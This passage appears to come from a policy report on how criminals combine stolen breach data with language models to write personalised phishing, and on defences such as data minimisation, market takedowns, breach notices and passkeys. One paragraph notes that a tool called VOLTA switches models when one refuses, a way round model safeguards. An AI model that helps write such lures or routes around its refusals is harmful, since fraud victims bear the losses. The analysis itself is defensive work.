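Ordinary people in France clearly receive personalized lures on a large scale. The evidence that criminals are using breaches faster is much weaker, because the quickest campaign may not have used the breach at all. A blank in the last column is also weak evidence that no model was used, since a researcher who sees one email usually can't tell whether a model wrote it.

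### Takeovers and losses

Official counts of reported account takeovers by criminals nearly tripled in the Netherlands, from 607 in 2024 to 1,742 in 2025, according to NL Times' *AI increases the dangers of phishing and cyberattacks, says Dutch data authority* (2026). The Dutch regulator warns that criminals use AI to make messages more realistic and use facts from earlier breaches to personalise them.

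Personalisation is unlikely to explain the whole increase. If every phisher had switched from generic to model-written personal emails between the two years and sent the same number, takeovers would have risen by a factor of 1.8, based on the like-for-like comparison in Czybik's trial. The rest would have to come from more attacks, more reporting, or models much better than those in the trial. Data breach notifications of all kinds rose by only 4%, so a general increase in reporting does not explain the rest, but organisations may have become better at spotting takeovers in particular.

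Annual loss totals can't be reliably divided into losses with and without AI, which makes it hard to look for a larger effect in them. The FBI adds up the losses that victims report to it, and UK Finance, the British banks' trade body, collects fraud figures from its members. A victim usually knows how much money was lost and roughly what story the criminal told, but not whether a model wrote the message or where the criminal got the facts in it.

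The effect could also be too small to see. If 8.6% of phishing emails were personal and each was 1.8 times as effective as a generic one, total clicks would be only about 7% higher than if none were personal. Reported losses can easily change by that much in a year because of a few very large thefts, a rise in cryptocurrency prices or a campaign encouraging victims to report.

UK Finance's figures are better suited than most to one test of the estimate, because they distinguish between payments a criminal made from the victim's account and payments the victim was tricked into making. Faster growth in the second kind would fit the estimate, but it would be hard to interpret because, since October 2024, British banks have had to refund most people who are tricked into sending a bank transfer. That gives victims more reason to report such payments and banks more reason to stop them.

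Most of what happens after a breach is never reported to regulators. CNIL received just over 2,500 complaints about the Free breach, or about one for every 9,600 contracts, while one campaign that used the data drew 160,000 clicks.

Models may mainly make familiar crimes faster and cheaper to commit, in which case victims would report the same kinds of crime as before. Models could also increase fraud indirectly by making hacking cheaper. More stolen records could then reach the market, and losses would rise even if criminals never used a model to write a lure.

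### Separating the data from the model

Most of this evidence mixes two effects. The *data effect* is what criminals gain by putting facts from a stolen record into a message. The *model effect* is what they gain by having a language model write the message instead of inserting the facts into a fixed template.

| | Fixed text | Model-written text |
|---|---|---|
| **No personal facts** | Ordinary spam | Spam that a model has polished or varied |
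| **Facts from a stolen record** | The French emails with IBANs, as far as anyone knows | The attack that the profit formula describes |

Comparing the two rows gives the data effect, and comparing the two columns gives the model effect. Czybik and colleagues compared model-written personal emails with generic ones, so their trial is mostly evidence about the data effect. They did not test a fixed template filled in with personal facts, so it remains unknown whether using the model was worth three cents per email.

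That gap matters a lot for stolen customer files, where every row has the same fields. Filling in a fixed text for the five million people whose IBANs leaked from Free costs almost nothing. At three cents a message, using a model to write to each of them would cost $150,000, nearly as much as the file itself. The model would have to persuade noticeably more people than the fixed text to justify the expense, and no published experiment has tested whether it does. Its advantage is probably greater with messy sources such as web pages or private messages, where no fixed text would suit everyone.

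The breach at Free could supply some of the missing evidence because only some customers had their IBANs stolen. A bank could compare fraud against those customers with fraud against the others, before and after the leak. The comparison would be imperfect because the customers with stolen IBANs had bought both internet and mobile service from Free, and may differ from the others in age or income.

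To look for an effect of language models, an email company could take the messages from one campaign and remove the names, addresses and account numbers. If the remaining text is the same in every message, the criminals used a template. If it varies, the company still has to find out whether the variation reflects facts about each recipient or only an attempt to get past filters. That requires the stolen records, which the breached company has but the email company usually doesn't. Finding out which recipients lost money also requires their banks' records.

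## Reducing the supply of personal data to criminals

Defenders could try to limit criminals' access to language models or to personal data. Nobody has much control over who uses a model once its files are public, although limiting access to models sounds more direct.

### What AI companies can block

Czybik and colleagues used only downloaded models in their experiment because they assumed that a criminal who wanted to stay hidden would avoid commercial services. When a model runs on a criminal's own computer, no company can refuse the requests or close the account.

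Refusals are a weak defence on commercial services too, because a fraudulent email often contains nothing that a genuine one would not. Ellen's real supplier might well send her a notice that her tariff ends next month, with a link to renew it. A fraudulent notice may differ only in who sends it and where the link leads, and the model may have no information about either. If the model refused to write such notices, the supplier's marketing staff couldn't use it for them.

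AI companies can detect misuse better by looking at everything an account does than by judging each request separately. One request for a tariff notice looks innocent, but ten thousand from an account with no connection to the supplier look odd. A large collection of infostealer logs is suspicious by itself. Anthropic could investigate the extortionist and the French activist because both used Claude, which runs on computers Anthropic can monitor.

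Closing such accounts hurts a criminal if the models he can run himself are worse, as they were at writing profiles in the small trial by Czybik's team. If a commercial model wrote lures as well as the team's researcher did, losing access to it would cost him about 44 cents per target at the middle conversion rate, far more than the price of a wholesale record. So bans are worthwhile, but they become less effective as downloadable models improve. VOLTA can already switch to another model when one refuses.

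### Eleven cents a record

With the like-for-like uplift and the middle conversion rate, the break-even price is about 11 cents a record. To reach that price, a measure that worked through price alone would have to make data as cheap as the National Public Data file at least 14 times as expensive.

A file with fewer useful facts is also worth less to a criminal, and one with fewer people gives him fewer chances to recover his costs. Reducing the number of people in a file matters less for bank fraud. A gang whose money mules can handle only 200 thefts needs about 144,000 generic emails to find its victims, so removing a tenth of the rows from a million-row file would hardly affect it.

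### Keeping fewer records

Under *data minimisation*, an organisation collects and keeps only the personal data it needs for a specific purpose. A *retention limit* is a date after which it deletes that data.

How long a company keeps records can substantially change the size of a breach. Suppose Ellen's supplier has a steady million customers, with a fifth leaving and being replaced each year. If it keeps former customers' records for ten years, its database holds three million people. If it deletes them after one year, it holds 1.2 million, and a thief gets 60% fewer. Former customers' records are less useful for a lure about a tariff, but their dates of birth and bank account numbers mostly stay correct. CNIL's 2026 notice on the Free breach also faulted Free Mobile for keeping data on former subscribers longer than it could justify.

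To decide whether it needs a field, the supplier could first log which staff and programs read that field over a few months. For fields in use, it could check whether storing less information would serve the same purpose. If it asked for Ellen's date of birth only to check that she was an adult, it could record that she was and discard the date. The record of her last payment has to stay in the accounts system, but the contractor that sends newsletters doesn't need a copy. If the supplier is still unsure whether it needs a field, it can hide the field for a month and see what breaks, which takes little work and is easy to reverse.

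California's privacy regulator, the California Privacy Protection Agency (CalPrivacy), runs a website called the Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP), where residents can ask data brokers to delete their data. Only residents may use it, so it has to check where people live. According to CalPrivacy's *DROP FAQ* (2026), another state agency does the check and DROP stores only the result. DROP also scrambles the email addresses and phone numbers that people enter, so that a broker can recognise only the ones it already holds.

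The regulator enforces the same principle on companies. In August, CalPrivacy (2026) announced that LocateSmarter, an Iowa data broker, had to pay $116,490, partly for failing to register on time. The company had also required people who wanted to opt out of the sale of their data to provide the last four digits of their Social Security numbers, the same detail that the fake Wells Fargo caller recited to Sasser.

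Data minimisation usually fails because copies of the data remain elsewhere. Deleting a row from the main database does not delete a contractor's copy, which is the kind of copy that leaked in the KARTE attack in Japan. NL Times reports that the Dutch regulator advises organisations against storing data centrally, so that one break-in exposes less data. Splitting data up makes sense for fields that nobody needs to see together, though it also gives the organisation more systems to protect.

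Minimisation is also limited because companies often need the facts that help a fraudster most. Free needed its customers' IBANs to collect their payments, and those IBANs made the fake Amazon bills look real. Even a file containing only names and email addresses would identify everyone on it as a customer. In the phone experiment at Arizona State, knowing only where people worked made the calls several times as effective. If a company kept little more than names and email addresses, a criminal would gain nothing by using a model to personalise each message, but could still send every customer the same fake notice from the company.

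### Companies that sold lists to fraudsters

Some criminals got personal data without a breach by buying it from marketing companies. US prosecutors have brought several cases over such sales, most of them involving letters that promised a cash prize or personal psychic services in return for a fee.

| Seller | What it sold to fraudsters | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Epsilon | Data on more than 30 million consumers, 2008 to 2017 | $150 million settlement; prison for two employees |
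| KBM Group | Data on millions of Americans | $42 million settlement |
| Macromark | Lists of potential victims | Guilty pleas by the company and an executive |
| Murray, an individual | Lists covering more than 7 million older Americans | Guilty plea in January 2026 |

Epsilon, one of the world's largest marketing companies, used statistical models to pick out the people most likely to respond to a client's letters. The Justice Department's *Marketing Company Agrees to Pay $150 Million for Facilitating Elder Fraud Schemes* says employees kept selling lists of these people to fraudsters even though they knew that those clients and similar ones had been arrested or charged. Some of the data came from charities and other honest clients, and some from other fraudsters, so the lists probably included people who had already fallen for a similar letter.

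Most of the settlement went to the victims. According to the Justice Department, the compensation program had returned $122 million to more than 200,000 people by 2024, an average of about $600 each. A court sentenced one former Epsilon executive to ten years in prison and a sales manager to four, as Colorado Public Radio's *Boulder man sentenced to 10 years in prison for mail fraud scheme* (2024) reported. The sentences came seven years after the sales stopped and 16 years after they began.

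The Murray case is a rare example of a known price that fraudsters paid for personal data. Murray sent Jamaican scammers at least 22,000 lists and earned over $5.2 million, according to the Justice Department. That is about 74 cents per person listed, close to what Flare's model estimated for a single email address and nearly seven times the 11-cent break-even price. Known victim losses exceeded $9.5 million. If that were the full amount, the scammers would have spent more than half of their takings on the lists, so the true losses were probably much higher.

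These buyers kept paying 74 cents because the records were of people selected for their age. The 11-cent figure is based on an average loss of $136 per victim, and a scammer who expects to take much more from an older person can afford a more expensive record. Moderately raising the price of data would therefore do least to protect the people criminals most want to reach.

Prosecution works better here because the sellers were identifiable people and companies within reach of US courts. At Murray's price, 30 million names would have brought Epsilon about $22 million, and the settlement was nearly seven times that. A legitimate company has good reason to avoid such a loss. But the cases don't stop thieves abroad or retrieve lists that fraudsters already hold.

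### One request to 650 data brokers

California's Delete Act regulates the lawful trade in personal data more broadly. It requires data brokers to register with CalPrivacy each year, and since 1 August 2026 they have had to process the deletion requests that residents submit through DROP. One request goes to more than 650 brokers. Each broker compares the scrambled identifiers it receives with its own records, deletes the data it is required to, and reports the result within 90 days.

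By early October, at least one broker had deleted data for 99% of DROP users, and 100 or more had done so for 70%, according to CalPrivacy. *California privacy agency director Kemp to leave after two-year tenure* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the service had over 600,000 users by 24 November, with an average of more than 200 deletions each. That is impressive for each user, but PPC Land quotes a member of the agency's board as saying that about 35 million Californians use the internet, so DROP has reached fewer than 2% of them. Bloomberg Government's *Most California Data Brokers Saw Few Privacy Opt-Out Requests* puts the agency's marketing budget at nearly $8 million, which is about $13 per user so far.

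A broker that ignores deletion requests can be fined $200 per request per day. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg, in *California's DROP Enforcement Phase Is Live* (2026), calculates that a broker that left 5,000 people's records undeleted for 45 days could owe $45 million. Penalties so far have been much smaller and have mostly concerned registration. A Virginia broker agreed to pay $36,400 for registering late, according to Law360's *Calif. Privacy Agency Keeps Regulatory Heat On Data Brokers*. Enforcement can still change what brokers sell. In one settlement, a broker called Datamasters had to stop selling lists of Californians with Alzheimer's disease, which are especially useful to scammers.

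The number of deletions also needs careful reading. In *What the Count Counts*, a review of the regulations written for Sirveil, a company with a privacy app, Tobin (2026) points out that the brokers themselves report each deletion. The first independent audits are due in 2028. A broker can still hold a lot of data about a person after a deletion, because the law exempts some data, including anything the person gave the broker directly. The broker may also leave the deleted record in its backups until it restores or uses them.

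That last exception matters for breaches because a thief who copies a backup gets the records that the broker has deleted from its live system. Brokers can also miss records, because they can find only those that contain an identifier the person entered. Someone who gives DROP a current email address and phone number may leave behind a record filed under an address from ten years ago. DROP reaches only brokers that register, and CalPrivacy's *Accuracy of Data Broker Registration Information* (2026) warns that some of them have supplied false information about what they collect and whom they share it with.

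There is some evidence that removal from a broker's files protects people when the broker is later hacked. The group that examined the National Public Data files reported that people who had used removal services were not in them. People elsewhere can pay such services to send opt-out requests for them, but the services face the same problems as DROP and have no law behind them that obliges every broker to comply. They also have to keep repeating the requests, because brokers constantly buy new data. DROP deals with this by letting brokers keep the minimum they need to recognise a person and go on honouring the request.

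A deletion request of this kind would do little for Ellen. Her supplier collected her data directly, so the law would not treat it as broker data even if she lived in California. Removing 2% of a state's internet users from brokers' lists also does not noticeably change the price of stolen records. DROP benefits the people who sign up, mainly by protecting them against future breaches and sales.

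### Trimming staff pages

The university experiment used no stolen data, so its lesson for organisations is about what they publish. Czybik and colleagues consider it unrealistic for universities and public bodies to remove names, roles and email addresses, which the public needs. They recommend removing unnecessary personal details instead.

The researchers' results leave it unclear what trimming public profiles would achieve, because the people with the longest profiles clicked least. If long profiles did confuse the model, cutting a detailed staff page to a few clear facts could make the phishing emails more convincing. If prominent people are simply more careful about invitations, cutting it would change nothing. The researchers conclude that having a lot of public information isn't necessarily a weakness.

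Separating a person's email address from the facts about them would bring the clearer gain, because the software used the address as its search term. Going by the like-for-like comparison, a person the software could no longer find might be a little over half as likely to click. An organisation could put a contact form or a shared departmental address on pages that describe someone's work. This would make it harder for outsiders to reach the right person, and it would give little protection where staff addresses follow a guessable pattern such as first name and surname.

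Any benefit from trimming may also be short-lived, since newer models should handle long pages better than those of early 2025. A criminal who can't find public facts can buy stolen ones, sometimes for less than the search would have cost.

### Paying thieves to delete data

After thieves take a database, its owner can offer them money to destroy it, as Instructure did after the Canvas breach. The thieves can take the money and keep a copy, and the owner has no way to check, so this is only in theory the most direct way to keep the data off the market.

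In February 2024, criminals stole data on about 190 million people from Change Healthcare, which processes medical claims for much of the US health system. Its parent company, UnitedHealth, paid a $22 million ransom in Bitcoin. The gang that ran the ransomware disappeared with the money without paying the partner who had carried out the attack, and he said he still had the data. Within weeks a second gang was demanding another payment and posting samples of the data.

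PowerSchool, whose software holds the records of tens of millions of pupils, paid the thieves after a break-in in December 2024 and received a video that supposedly showed them deleting the files. In May 2025, somebody began using data from the same theft to send extortion demands to individual school districts.

These cases may make thieves seem less reliable than they are, because those who keep their word don't make the news. Gangs that regularly extort companies also have some reason to keep their promises, since otherwise nobody would pay them. But that reason weakens when a gang is about to close down, as in the Change Healthcare case, or when several people hold copies of the data.

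UnitedHealth paid a ransom of about 12 cents per person, at least 15 times the wholesale price asked for the National Public Data file. If buyers of bulk data pay a cent or less per person, a thief can earn far more from the data's owner, and a gang that expects a ransom may not look for fraudsters to sell to. However, ransoms of this size also make stealing the next database more attractive, and a thief who has been paid can still sell a copy of the file. A ransom may delay a sale long enough to warn the people in the file, but nobody can safely assume that the thief has deleted the data.

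### Closing markets

Police have repeatedly shut down the forums where criminals trade databases. US authorities and their foreign partners took over RaidForums in 2022, when members were already moving to a replacement, BreachForums. The authorities seized BreachForums in May 2024, but a new version was online about two weeks later. Criminals moved to Telegram partly in response to this pressure, since opening a new channel there requires only a phone number and a few minutes.

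Telegram's owners can act against those channels in ways police cannot. In the study by Marjanov and colleagues, the company's decision to cooperate with law enforcement was the strongest predictor of how long a channel lasted, ahead of its language, size or what it sold. By the end of the study, 79% of the channels that offered stolen data had gone quiet or disappeared. Three quarters of those with membership records were at their largest in their final week, which suggests Telegram removed them while they were still growing. News of the policy in January 2025 also set off a wave of departures, but the effect soon faded.

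Channel operators prepare for bans. One channel selling infostealer logs had more than 2,000 members in January 2025 and opened a backup the next month. When Telegram banned the main channel in June, the operator renamed the backup and continued there. Telegram banned the backup a month later, when it had just under 700 members, about a fifth of the original's peak. The researchers found no third channel. Repeated bans can apparently discourage an operator, but finding each channel takes work.

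Gateway channels look like a better target, because there are few of them and members of a banned channel would have more trouble finding its replacement without them. The researchers call moderating them essential, but it would do little against personalised phishing, because gateways rarely link to the channels that trade databases and personal information.

Takedowns destroy sellers' reputations, which makes cheating easier and so raises what a buyer pays for each genuine record. Nobody has published a comparison of prices before and after a takedown, but it is possible to estimate how much cheating would raise that cost to the 11-cent threshold. A record priced at 0.8 cents would reach it only if more than nine in ten sellers were frauds, while a fresh customer file at five cents a person would reach it if a little over half were. Disrupting markets could therefore raise the cost of new,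 smaller files past the threshold, assuming buyers can't test a sample first, and would probably also drive some buyers away.

Bans and seizures would not affect old files that already circulate for free, such as the National Public Data files, because neither can raise the price above zero.

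## Making leaked data less useful after a breach

Ellen Marsh can't change her date of birth, and few people would move house because their energy supplier leaked their address. Once facts like these have leaked, defenders can only change what a thief gains by knowing them. He can use them to impersonate Ellen to her bank, or to convince her that he works there. Both tricks fail if companies stop accepting personal facts as proof of identity and give Ellen a better way to check who is contacting her. In the profit formula, these measures mostly lower the click rate and the conversion rate, whereas takedowns and deletion rights affect the cost of data.

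### Do breach notices work?

Between 2003 and 2018, all 50 US states passed laws requiring organisations to notify people whose data they had lost. The states acted in different years, so researchers could compare those that already had a law with those that didn't.

In *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) estimated that these laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by 6.1%. They used complaints that victims made to the US Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009. The drop could have occurred because people who get a notice can alert their bank or freeze their credit file, and because companies may improve their security to avoid having to send notices.

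*Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* (Kesari, 2024) covers two decades of state breach notification laws and estimates the effects of different provisions separately. It compares each state with a weighted mix of other states, a method called synthetic control. Basic notice requirements reduced reports of identity theft by about 3–5%. Requiring companies to tell a state regulator as well reduced them by about 10%, as did requiring notices when the stolen data was encrypted. Laws that required notices even for low-risk breaches increased reports by about 5%.

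That increase may not mean more crime, because a letter about stolen data could prompt people to check their accounts and report a theft they would otherwise have missed or ignored. The same effect would make all the other provisions look less useful than they are.

Victim surveys provide weaker evidence. *Estimating the Social Cost of Corporate Data Breaches* (2026) reports that identity theft in 2008 cost $429 per victim who had received a breach notice and $717 per victim who had not. By 2021, both figures were about $222, a change the paper attributes to chip cards and a redesigned survey. The survey compares only victims, so it misses people who avoided identity theft because of a notice.

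None of these studies measured phishing. If notices lowered phishing's conversion rate by the same 6.1%, the break-even price of a record would fall from 11.4 cents to 10.5, which would do little to deter a criminal who buys data in bulk. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024) calls the question of whether the laws work "far from settled".

### What a notice should say

US organisations sent just over 471 million breach notices in the first half of 2026, more than one for every person in the country, according to the Identity Theft Resource Center's *The Weekly Breach Breakdown* (2026). 24% of the notices explained how the attack happened, the lowest share the center has recorded.

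That detail matters to other companies, but Ellen can do little with it. The security news site WeLiveSecurity's *What to do when a data breach notice tells you almost nothing* lists what a recipient needs to know: what data was exposed, when, whether the thieves copied it or only had access to it, and what to do next. Three quarters of victims want a plain list of the stolen data.

A good notice would also describe the scams that the stolen data makes possible. Many companies add a general warning. Lidl, for example, told customers in several European countries to beware of phishing after a supplier lost their data (Muncaster, 2026, *Lidl Notifies Customers of Third-Party Data Breach*). Ellen's supplier could be more specific and tell her that a caller who knows her tariff and last payment may still be a fraudster.

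Specific warnings seem to help. In the phone experiment by Figueiredo and colleagues, fewer people gave in to the automated caller as the warnings became more specific. But the participants were playing a role and had just heard the warning, so the effect on customers who skimmed a warning email a month earlier would probably be smaller.

Notices also have to reach people before criminals do. For *Here's Why Data Breach Disclosure is so Hard* (Hunt, 2026), Claude analysed more than eight years of emails between Hunt and organisations whose data had reached him. Of the 73 he contacted with his standard email, one took four weeks to reply. Another said twice, three weeks apart, that it had found no unauthorised access, then traced the leak to an exposed database server after he sent it the data. These cases probably make companies look worse than they are on average, because Hunt has less reason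 to write to organisations that find and announce their own breaches.

A fast notice can reach many people before they come to harm. In 2020, Ledger, which makes devices for storing cryptocurrency offline, lost the names, phone numbers and addresses of about 272,000 customers. The company learned of the breach in July, and the file appeared publicly in December. Abramova and Böhme surveyed 104 of those customers for *Anatomy of a High-Profile Data Breach* (2023). Almost half had learned of the breach from Ledger's emails and another 40% from social or online media. Seven had noticed suspicious activity first, and one had found an empty wallet.

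Criminals also imitate breach notices. Clubic's *La CNIL dénonce de fausses associations qui piègent les victimes* (2026) reported that in June 2026 the French regulator warned about emails from fake associations offering to help people whose data had leaked. A real notice is therefore safer without a link. It can ask Ellen to open the supplier's app or type in the supplier's web address, where she should find the same text. Fewer people will follow up on a notice without a link, but those who do will learn a habit that also protects them from fake notices.

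### Personal facts as proof

Knowledge-based verification, which asks questions only the real person is supposed to be able to answer, fails once the answers leak. In 2015 the US tax agency reported that thieves using personal data stolen elsewhere had tried to open about 200,000 people's tax records through its website, which relied on such questions, and had succeeded about half the time. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), which apply to US federal agencies' online services, forbid using such questions to verify identity.

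Many banks, phone companies and help desks still verify callers by asking for personal details, such as a date of birth, because these questions are quick and work for anyone who can talk. Suppose someone rings Ellen's supplier, says he is her husband and asks to change the phone number on the account. Instead of asking for her date of birth, the agent can send a request to her app or ring the number already on file. If she has lost her phone, the supplier can delay the change for a few days and notify her through every contact method already on file, so that she has time to object.

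Calling a customer on the number on file is only as safe as the phone company's own identity checks. A thief who persuades the company to move the customer's number to his SIM card will receive the call and any codes sent by text. Phone companies therefore need to stop relying on security questions that leaked data can answer before anyone else can rely on their numbers.

Banks also undermine their own advice when they ring customers and ask for a date of birth "for security". Customers who get used to this will answer the same question from a fraudster. The fake Wells Fargo caller did the reverse, reciting part of Sasser's Social Security number as supposed proof that he worked for the bank.

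A *credit freeze* has a similar effect for loans and new accounts in someone else's name. It stops lenders from seeing a person's credit file, so most will refuse an application even if every detail on it is correct. The Identity Theft Resource Center's *Malicious Insiders Surge as H1 2026 Data Compromises Set Pace* (2026) recommends a freeze for everyone, on the assumption that everyone's data has already leaked.

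### What a customer can change

Passwords are the easiest leaked data to replace, but asking people to replace them works poorly. In *(How) Do people change their passwords after a breach?*, a 2020 study that observed people's real passwords, only 21 of 63 people with an account on a breached site changed theirs, and 13% did so within three months. Reported rates are higher in surveys. Abramova and Böhme cite one in which 88% of breach victims said they had changed their passwords.

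*Nudging Users to Change Breached Passwords Using the Protection Motivation Theory* (2024) tested messages that explained the danger and messages that explained how to change the password. People who got both were more likely to change their passwords, but the effect was small.

A website can make leaked passwords less useful by checking for them when users sign in. The site converts the password into a fixed code, called a hash, and sends the first few characters to a service that stores the hashes of leaked passwords. The service returns every hash that starts with those characters, and the site checks for a full match on its own computers, so the service never receives the password or its full hash. If there is a match, the site makes the user choose a new password. This protects users from thieves who try leaked passwords on other sites, but a user could still type the new password into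 a fake page.

*Passkeys* close that gap. When Ellen creates one, her phone generates a pair of linked digital keys, keeps the private key and gives the website the public one. At each sign-in, the website sends a random number, the phone checks her fingerprint and signs the number with the private key, and the website verifies the signature. The phone ties the key to the website's real address, so it won't use the key on a copy of the site at another address.

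Google reported in 2019 that codes sent by text had stopped 96% of bulk phishing attacks on its accounts but only 76% of targeted ones. Targeted attackers can persuade the victim to read out the code. Google also reported that nobody who signed in only with a physical security key had lost an account to targeted phishing.

Singapore added passkeys to Singpass, its national login, in July 2026. According to MDDI, the country's digital ministry, people can still sign in with a QR code, face verification or a text code. A fake page could claim that passkeys aren't working and ask for a text code. People get the full protection of passkeys only if they can turn off the older methods.

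Email addresses can change too. Ellen can give each company a different *masked address*, and a forwarding service delivers everything to her real inbox. If spam arrives at the address she gave only to her supplier, she knows the supplier leaked or sold it. She can then switch that address off and give the supplier a new one. Masked addresses also make it harder to combine data from different breaches, because the lookup bot that Bergeron found matches people by email address.

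Just after a leak, a fake bill sent to the masked email address a customer gave only to that supplier looks more genuine than one sent to her ordinary inbox. Until she replaces the address, she can't rely on it to tell whether a bill is real. Phone numbers are harder to replace, and home addresses are harder still. One Ledger customer had used a separate email address and phone number for the order but had to give a genuine postal address. Two others received convincing parcels containing tampered devices. Trezor, a competitor whose shipping partner leaked the details of over 13,000 customers, now plans a delivery option that doesn't link customers' identities to their shipping details, according to SC Media's *Trezor confirms shipping partner data breach affecting over 13,000 customers* (2026).

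### Checking who is calling or texting

A phone displays whatever name or number the caller's system sends. It also groups texts by sender name, so the fake Revolut text appeared among the bank's genuine ones. Ellen needs to check through a channel the caller doesn't control.

In 2023, the British bank Monzo introduced *in-app call status*, which lets a customer check the bank's app during a call to see whether the bank is on the line. This works only if the customer remembers to look and the caller doesn't talk her out of it. British customers of many banks can also hang up and dial 159, which connects them to their own bank from any phone.

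A *sender registry* lets phone networks check the sender names on text messages before delivering them. In Singapore, organisations register the names they send texts under, and networks deliver texts under a registered name only if they come from the organisation that registered it. Registration became mandatory in January 2023, after which texts with unregistered names were labelled "Likely-SCAM" (IMDA, *Enhanced measures against scam SMS*, 2023).

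IMDA, the telecoms regulator, reported that scams through text messages fell by 64% between the last quarter of 2021 and the second quarter of 2022, after the registry opened on a voluntary basis in March 2022. The registry doesn't account for the whole drop, because the starting quarter included a wave of texts posing as the bank OCBC, and banks began removing links from their own texts in January 2022. By the second quarter, texts accounted for only about 8% of reported scams, so even a perfect registry would not have stopped most of them.

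Singapore's government put all its agencies' texts under one name, gov.sg, in July 2024. The Ministry of Digital Development and Information counts 391 million texts sent since then and no scam texts from that name, which 84% of the public recognise. Yet reported scams by people posing as government officials rose by 123.6% in 2025, while total scam cases fell by 27.6%, according to The Online Citizen's *Scam cases in Singapore fall 27.6 per cent in first recorded decrease* (2026).

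This is most likely because impostors use phone calls and messaging apps, which the registry doesn't cover. Singapore is now extending the idea to calls. The police began testing a common number prefix for government calls in November 2026. Networks blocked more than 70 million suspected scam calls in the first half of that year.

### A shop that loses a million order histories

Suppose an online shop loses the names, phone numbers and order histories of a million customers, but no email addresses, passwords or card numbers. The thieves can text or ring those customers about a refund for something they really bought. SafePal, which makes cryptocurrency wallets, faced a similar risk in August 2026, when a security flaw exposed the personal and order details of nearly 40,000 customers (Cerrudo, 2026, *SafePal Warns of Phishing Risk*).

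The university trial suggests how far the shop has to reduce clicks and conversions on personalised lures. In the trial, 1,000 personalised emails brought in an estimated $332 before costs, compared with $189 for generic ones. After writing and delivery costs, personalising is no more profitable than sending a generic lure if the personalised lure's click rate times its conversion rate falls by 34%. Cutting each rate by a fifth would be enough. If the criminal fills in a fixed template and avoids the cost of the model, the fall has to be 43%, or about a quarter off each rate. Shoppers may respond to texts differently than university staff did to emails, but reductions of this size look possible.

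| When | Action | Term of the formula |
|---|---|---|
| First day | Close the hole and list the fields and customers affected | None directly |
| First day | Tell staff to reject names, phone numbers and order details as proof | Lowers conversion rate |
| First day | Hold refunds to new cards and changes of delivery address | Lowers payoff |
| First day | Post a notice on the home page and in customers' accounts | Lowers click rate |
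| First week | Email every customer | Lowers click rate |
| First week | Register the shop's sender name and report fake sites | Lowers click rate, raises delivery cost |
| First week | Tell banks and couriers which stories to expect | Lowers conversion rate |
| First month | Introduce passkeys and let customers turn off older sign-in methods | Lowers conversion rate |
| First month | Replace customer reference numbers and delete old orders | Lowers click rate, shrinks the next leak |

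The instruction to staff is the first protective measure because it takes effect within an hour and needs nothing from customers. The hold on refunds gives the shop time to work out what it has lost. In the EU and UK, the shop must normally also tell the regulator within 72 hours.

The thieves have phone numbers but no email addresses, so the shop should contact customers by email and promise not to ring or text anyone about the breach or a refund until further notice. Customers can then treat any such call or text as fake, however much the caller or sender knows about their orders. The thieves could find some email addresses in other breaches, so the shop's email should still contain no links.

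Emailing a million people at once would probably overload the shop's phone lines, so the shop could spread the emails over three or four days. If it chose the order at random, it could compare fraud reports from customers who had received the notice with reports from those still waiting. That would directly measure the notice's effect on phishing, which the studies of US laws could not do.

### Who carries the cost

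Emailing a notice costs almost nothing, but answering the calls that follow is more expensive. If one customer in 50 rings the shop and each call costs $5, the notice costs $100,000. At the click and conversion rates above, about 2,400 of the million customers would fall for model-written lures, losing $332,000 in total. The notice would have to prevent 30% of those losses to be worth its cost. The shop pays for the notice but its customers get the benefit, which is a good argument for requiring notices by law. Registering a sender name is cheap for a large company. In Singapore it costs S$500 plus S$200 a year, according to the law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners' *IMDA to implement full SMS Sender ID registration from 31 January 2023*.

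Apps and passkeys also exclude people who don't have a smartphone, share one, or find security prompts hard to follow. Research on some of these groups is only beginning. *I'm trying not to get hacked* (2026), for example, observed seven adults with intellectual and developmental disabilities responding to realistic notifications. Companies can offer a physical key, a code by post or a visit to a branch. These alternatives should be slower than the app but should not ask for a date of birth, or thieves will claim not to own a smartphone.

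Notices also shift work onto the victims. After the Ledger breach, just over half of the customers increased their use of multi-factor authentication, 22 moved their cryptocurrency off their devices, and 18 improved their home security. Romanosky and colleagues cite the legal scholar Fred Cate's objection that notices are too little if breaches cause harm and an unnecessary expense if they don't, and that people may stop reading them. Companies should therefore start with measures that customers don't have to carry out, such as refusing leaked facts as proof and blocking leaked passwords.

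Verification does least against frauds in which the victim willingly pays. Someone who spends weeks chatting with a friendly stranger about investments has no company to verify and no fake login page to avoid. According to the Identity Theft Resource Center's *The 2026 ITRC Trends in Identity Report* (2026), 36% of people who sought help with a compromised identity had shared their information with a scammer, while 10% attributed the problem to a breach. The two categories may overlap, because victims usually can't tell whether the scammer started with leaked data.

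For these victims, the remaining chance to stop the fraud is when they pay. A bank can hold a large first transfer to a new recipient for a day and ask the customer what it is for. This also delays legitimate payments, and a scammer can coach the victim on what to answer. It doesn't protect someone who already holds cryptocurrency and can send it without a bank.
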